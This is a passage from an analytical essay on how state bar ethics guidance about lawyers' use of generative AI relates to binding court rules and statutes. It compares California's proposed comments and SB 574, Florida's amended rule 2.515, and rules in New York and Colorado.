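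But the dental board lost over letters, not a formal rule. The court noted that the board had not used powers that would have involved a politically accountable official. Informal documents are therefore safer only if they are actually advisory.

Even nonbinding guidance can create antitrust risk. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a couple buying a house wrote to 36 lawyers to find one who would examine the title for less than the county bar's suggested minimum fee. Nineteen replied, and none offered a lower price. The county bar could not discipline anyone, but the Virginia State Bar had published ethics opinions under which habitually charging less could count as evidence of misconduct. The Supreme Court held that the arrangement was illegal price fixing. Today's opinions on AI and flat fees are far from a minimum price list, but a bar that suggested a standard AI charge would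 take a similar risk.

Having the state's highest court adopt the text is often the safest course under antitrust law, because a court acts as the state itself when it makes rules for lawyers. Antitrust law therefore explains medical boards' caution better than it explains state bars' preference for opinions over rules.

### California's proposed comments

When California's State Bar trustees asked their ethics committee for recommendations in May 2023, the options included an advisory opinion and changes to the conduct rules or statutes, according to a State Bar memo. The committee chose guidance and also recommended working with the legislature and the state supreme court on possible regulations. No rule changes were proposed until after the court's letter of August 2025, 21 months after the guidance.

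The letter is good evidence that guidance can prepare the way for something more official, because the court named the guidance as the source of the principles it wanted the bar to consider. But the court asked about comments rather than rules, and the committee's proposals would change the comments to six rules without changing the text of the rules themselves.

The committee published a first draft in March 2026 and a second in June. LawNext (2026) quotes much of the first draft, and the State Bar of California describes the second.

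| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Lawyers must independently review and verify any output they use for a client | Lawyers must use professional judgment about inputs and outputs, and verify the authorities they cite |
| Telling clients | Required if the technology poses a significant risk or materially affects the work | Lawyers must keep evaluating what they need to communicate |
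| Confidentiality | Putting information into AI "reveals" it if there is a material risk of improper access, retention or use | The risk must be substantial, and concern improper use |
| Candor to courts | Lawyers must verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | No change |
| Supervision | Firms need AI procedures, and staff need instruction | No change |

Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) reported that the June draft raised the threshold for confidentiality violations and broadened the competence requirements. The competence comment became broader in covering what lawyers put into a tool, but its duty to verify became narrower. The March wording would have required the lawyer with several hundred leases to summarize to verify every summary used for the client, while under the June wording the lawyer could argue that testing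 a sample was a reasonable exercise of judgment, as the ABA's committee allows.

LawNext wrote that the amendments would make AI duties part of the "enforceable rules". That overstates their effect, since comments only guide how a rule is interpreted. But the comments would have modestly higher status than the 2023 guidance, because lawyers would see them whenever they looked up the rule.

The drafts also leave out AI agents, or "agentic AI", although the court's letter told the bar to consider comments on them. Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, pointed out that the term appears nowhere in the proposal. Stephens works for Steno, a company that sells services to law firms.

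Stephens gives the example of a lawyer who tells an agent to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research the counterarguments and draft a response. The agent might make dozens of decisions, and an early mistake may go unnoticed if the lawyer has to verify only the final draft, but the agent saves no time if the lawyer has to verify every step. Stephens also worries that national firms would apply California's restrictions everywhere, because it is easier to run one set of tools than several.

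The objection was partly out of date when it appeared on July 2. It quoted the March requirement to verify "any output", which the committee had already replaced. But the gap on agents remained. The State Bar's summary of the June draft mentions a new definition of AI but no advice specific to agents.

The committee had instead added a section on agents to the guidance in May. This is the clearest sign of crowding out in California, because a request for official comments led to more guidance. The committee had some reason for its choice, since comments about technology in general also apply to agents, as LawNext noted, and a comment written around the agents of 2026 could soon look dated.

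The second comment period closed on August 6 without leading to adoption. A statute on the same subject should take effect 11 days before the third comment period ends.

### The statute that came from advice to judges

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), the bill was modeled on the court decision in *Noland v. Land of the Free* and on Standard 10.80 of the state's judicial administration standards, which covers judges who use generative AI. The committee quoted the State Bar's guidance only to describe the risks of the technology. Reed Smith described the bill as codifying that guidance, but the committee's account makes it a weaker example of guidance becoming law.

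The wording supports the committee. The January version of the bill prohibited lawyers from putting "confidential, personal identifying, or other nonpublic information" into a public AI system, and the standard for judges contains the same list. Both also include an instruction to consider disclosing AI use in content for the public, which makes more sense for a court that publishes opinions than for a lawyer. The rule on citations follows a sentence in *Noland* almost word for word.

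California's standards of judicial administration are recommendations, so soft law did supply text for a binding rule, though not the soft law written for lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom’s Desk* correctly identifies the source as the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts. The State Bar's guidance contains similar advice on confidentiality and checking, which probably explains Reed Smith's description.

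Lawmakers removed the bill's provisions against discriminatory uses of AI and biased content. They also dropped *Noland*'s requirement that lawyers read the cases they cite, leaving only a duty to have "personally verified" each citation. The State Bar's nonbinding 2026 guidance kept the reading requirement, so on this point it is stricter than the law.

Lawmakers also added a duty that was in neither source. In the final text published by GovBuddy, a lawyer who uses generative AI must disclose that use to the court "for all documents submitted to the court". The legislature's official summary of the bill omits this duty, and so does *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026), though its list of lawyers' obligations is otherwise useful. The clause does not specify what a lawyer must write or how much AI use counts. If most lawyers soon use AI for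 some part of every brief, most briefs will carry a disclosure and judges will learn little from it.

There is little sign that the guidance reduced demand for the statute. The Senate passed the final version 39 to 0 and the Assembly 75 to 0. The State Bar's executive director told a committee that the bar then had no official position on the bill, according to Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee*. Critics called the bill duplicative, but mostly because of the existing conduct rules.

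Fabricated citations were a much stronger influence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) describes the brief in *Noland*, in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated, and cites Damien Charlotin's count of 1,641 legal decisions involving AI-fabricated content. Those cases would almost certainly have produced a rule on citations even if the State Bar had published nothing.

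The ban on entering confidential information is harder to attribute to scandal, because the leading cases were not about leaks. Lawmakers probably included the ban because the standard for judges has one. One supporter, Oakland Privacy, also argued that consent means little when people are caught up in a lawsuit, which might justify a ban with no exception for client consent.

### Florida's local orders and the statewide rule

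In 2023, leaders of Florida's conference of appeals court judges adopted what Mark Klingensmith, who chaired it, called a "wait-and-see attitude". Florida Bar News' *AI missteps in court filings prompt Florida Bar rules review* reports that they wanted to see whether the bar would deal with AI. The bar's special committee on AI was already at work. It asked for the ethics opinion that became Opinion 24-1 and proposed comments on AI to several conduct rules.

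This is direct evidence that the prospect of guidance can delay a rule, but the delay was short. The bar's governors approved the opinion on January 19, 2024. Afterward the bar's president said that some appeals judges were seeing AI-generated briefs with errors. On February 20 the judges asked two bar committees to consider changing the rules on court filings.

The judges' letter also shows how guidance can provide the basis for a binding rule. They suggested that lawyers might certify that they had prepared a filing consistently with the duties described in Opinion 24-1, particularly competence and candor. If the committees had agreed, an advisory opinion would have become part of a standard that lawyers certified they had met each time they filed a brief.

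The subcommittee that took up the request instead focused on Federal Rule 11, under which anyone who signs a federal court paper certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis. It found this older, binding rule a more attractive model than a month-old ethics opinion. One trial judge, Matt Whyte, wanted to adopt Rule 11 in full because lawyers already knew it and courts had spent decades interpreting it.

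Two years later Florida still had no statewide rule on AI in filings, and several local courts had written their own. In February, Chief Judge Leah Case (2026) issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Filers of Court Documents* for four counties, including Volusia. It required anyone who used generative AI to prepare a filing to disclose it on the document and certify that they had checked the citations, quotations and legal analysis. Judges could strike a filing that broke the order or impose a fine.

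On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida replaced these orders in *In re Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026). Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz called the local orders reasonable but wrote that they had created a "patchwork" of different obligations. The court amended rule 2.515 so that anyone who signs a filing, whether a lawyer or a person without one, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Judges may punish violations with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Local courts may no longer require disclosure of AI use or their own certificates of accuracy. The changes took effect on June 15.

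| Text | Duty concerning citations | Telling the court about AI | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's Seventh Circuit, February 2026 | Verify citations, quotations and analysis if AI was used | Required | Binding until June 15, 2026 |
| Florida rule 2.515, as amended | Authorities must exist and be accurately cited | Local courts may not require it | Binding |
| California's proposed comments, June 2026 | Verify that authorities exist and are not misstated | Not required | Proposed; would guide interpretation |
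| California SB 574 | Personally verify every citation | Required for all court documents | Binding from January 1, 2027 |

Florida's rule is broader than the local orders because it applies even when no one used AI, but it is also narrower in one respect. Suppose a lawyer's AI tool cites a real case, with the correct volume and page, for something the case does not hold. Judge Case's order clearly covered that error, since the lawyer had to certify the legal analysis. Under the new rule, the lawyer could argue that the case exists and the citation is accurate. A judge might well reject that argument, and the rule separately requires good grounds for the document as a whole.

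Little of Opinion 24-1 appears in the final rule. The court did not cite it, and the rule covers none of its advice on confidentiality, fees or supervision. The local orders had more influence. They gave the court a reason to act, and the court added an express power to punish because those orders included one.

Florida and California now have nearly opposite rules on disclosure. Starting in January, a California lawyer must tell the court about using generative AI, while a local judge in Florida may not require that disclosure as a condition of filing. The two states' advisory opinions never differed this much.

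### Binding rules that came before guidance

New York's court system had adopted a rule on AI, Part 161, by June 2026. According to *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (Black, 2026), lawyers and parties who use AI must understand what it can and cannot do and make sure their submissions are accurate and cite no fictitious authority.

Black considers both states' rules unnecessary, arguing that lawyers have always had to read their cases and that the recent errors are a problem of competence rather than technology. This describes the duty fairly but is not a complete argument against the rules. A rule that everyone signs can reach people without lawyers, whom the professional conduct rules do not cover. Florida's rule also replaced local requirements that lawyers had to look up court by court.

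New York's most detailed guidance came after its court rule. The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the association's 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on October 31. The guidelines cover subjects that the court rule, as Black describes it, does not, such as fees and the use of AI to record conversations. The association had published a task force report in 2024, so the state already had some advice before Part 161.

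Colorado also began with its official texts. After the fabricated citations of 2023, its supreme court told the committee on the conduct rules to consider amendments. The committee tried to write language that would not need changing with each new technology. According to Colorado Lawyer, the court approved the committee's three recommendations unchanged in January 2026. One is a new paragraph in the introductory Scope section, under which a lawyer may be "held accountable" for violations that result from using AI. The other two are comments on competence, so none of the three changes the text of a rule. The court set up another committee to write practical guidance only in September 2025, when work on the amendments was nearly done.

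In these states, guidance seems to complement official rules more than it replaces them. A short rule on citations leaves lawyers with many questions, which bar associations then try to answer.

### What fabricated citations would have brought about anyway

Federal courts are a useful comparison because they faced the same problem without ethics opinions of their own. In 2024 the federal appeals court in New York held in *Park v. Kim* that it needed no special rule for invented cases because Rule 11 already covered them. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring lawyers to certify that they had not used AI or had checked its work. It dropped the proposal after opponents argued that it was unnecessary, according to Florida Bar News. Individual federal judges, however, issued their own orders.

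Existing rules can therefore keep new ones from being adopted even without guidance. A committee that says the current conduct rules are enough is partly repeating an argument that judges and lawyers would have made anyway.

The binding texts in Florida and New York deal mainly with accuracy in court, and so does much of SB 574. Fabricated citations embarrassed judges, were easy to prove and appeared in public records. The court in *Mata v. Avianca* sanctioned lawyers over them in June 2023, five months before California published its guidance. Without the ethics opinions, courts would still have punished lawyers for fabricated citations, and some would have written rules. At most, the bar's work postponed Florida's request for a rule by a few months and gave the judges a text to cite in their letter.

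Guidance contributed more in California. The court's letter started from the guidance, and the proposed comments on confidentiality, communication and supervision cover much more than fake cases. Those comments have also moved most slowly and would have the least force.

Comparing states that have guidance with those that do not reveals little about whether guidance delays or prepares binding rules. California, Florida and New York all had some form of guidance before their binding texts, but they are three of the four largest states, with more lawyers, more AI errors and better staffed institutions than most. They would probably have adopted both kinds of text early even if neither affected the other. Early binding rules also do not always last. Colorado replaced its general AI law before the law's main duties began.

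The delay hypothesis is more plausible for subjects that rarely cause public scandal. No state discussed here has adopted a binding rule on whether a flat fee must fall when AI saves time, or on how many contract summaries a lawyer must check. Clients seldom learn enough about these matters to complain. Rules on reasonable fees and competence already apply, so it is hard to tell whether guidance is delaying a new rule or no one wants one.

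AI agents may provide a better test, because state bars are writing advice before courts have seen many failures. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reported on December 3 that the Florida Bar has proposed an advisory opinion under which agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's judgment. The limit on negotiating claims was already in Opinion 24-1. Florida has returned to nonbinding advice six months after its supreme court adopted a binding rule.

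Some lawyers want a more direct route to binding rules. A New York City Bar Association committee has called for a national AI framework within the ABA's Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. State courts would still have to adopt it one at a time, a process that was slow even for the ABA's much less demanding 2012 comment on technology.
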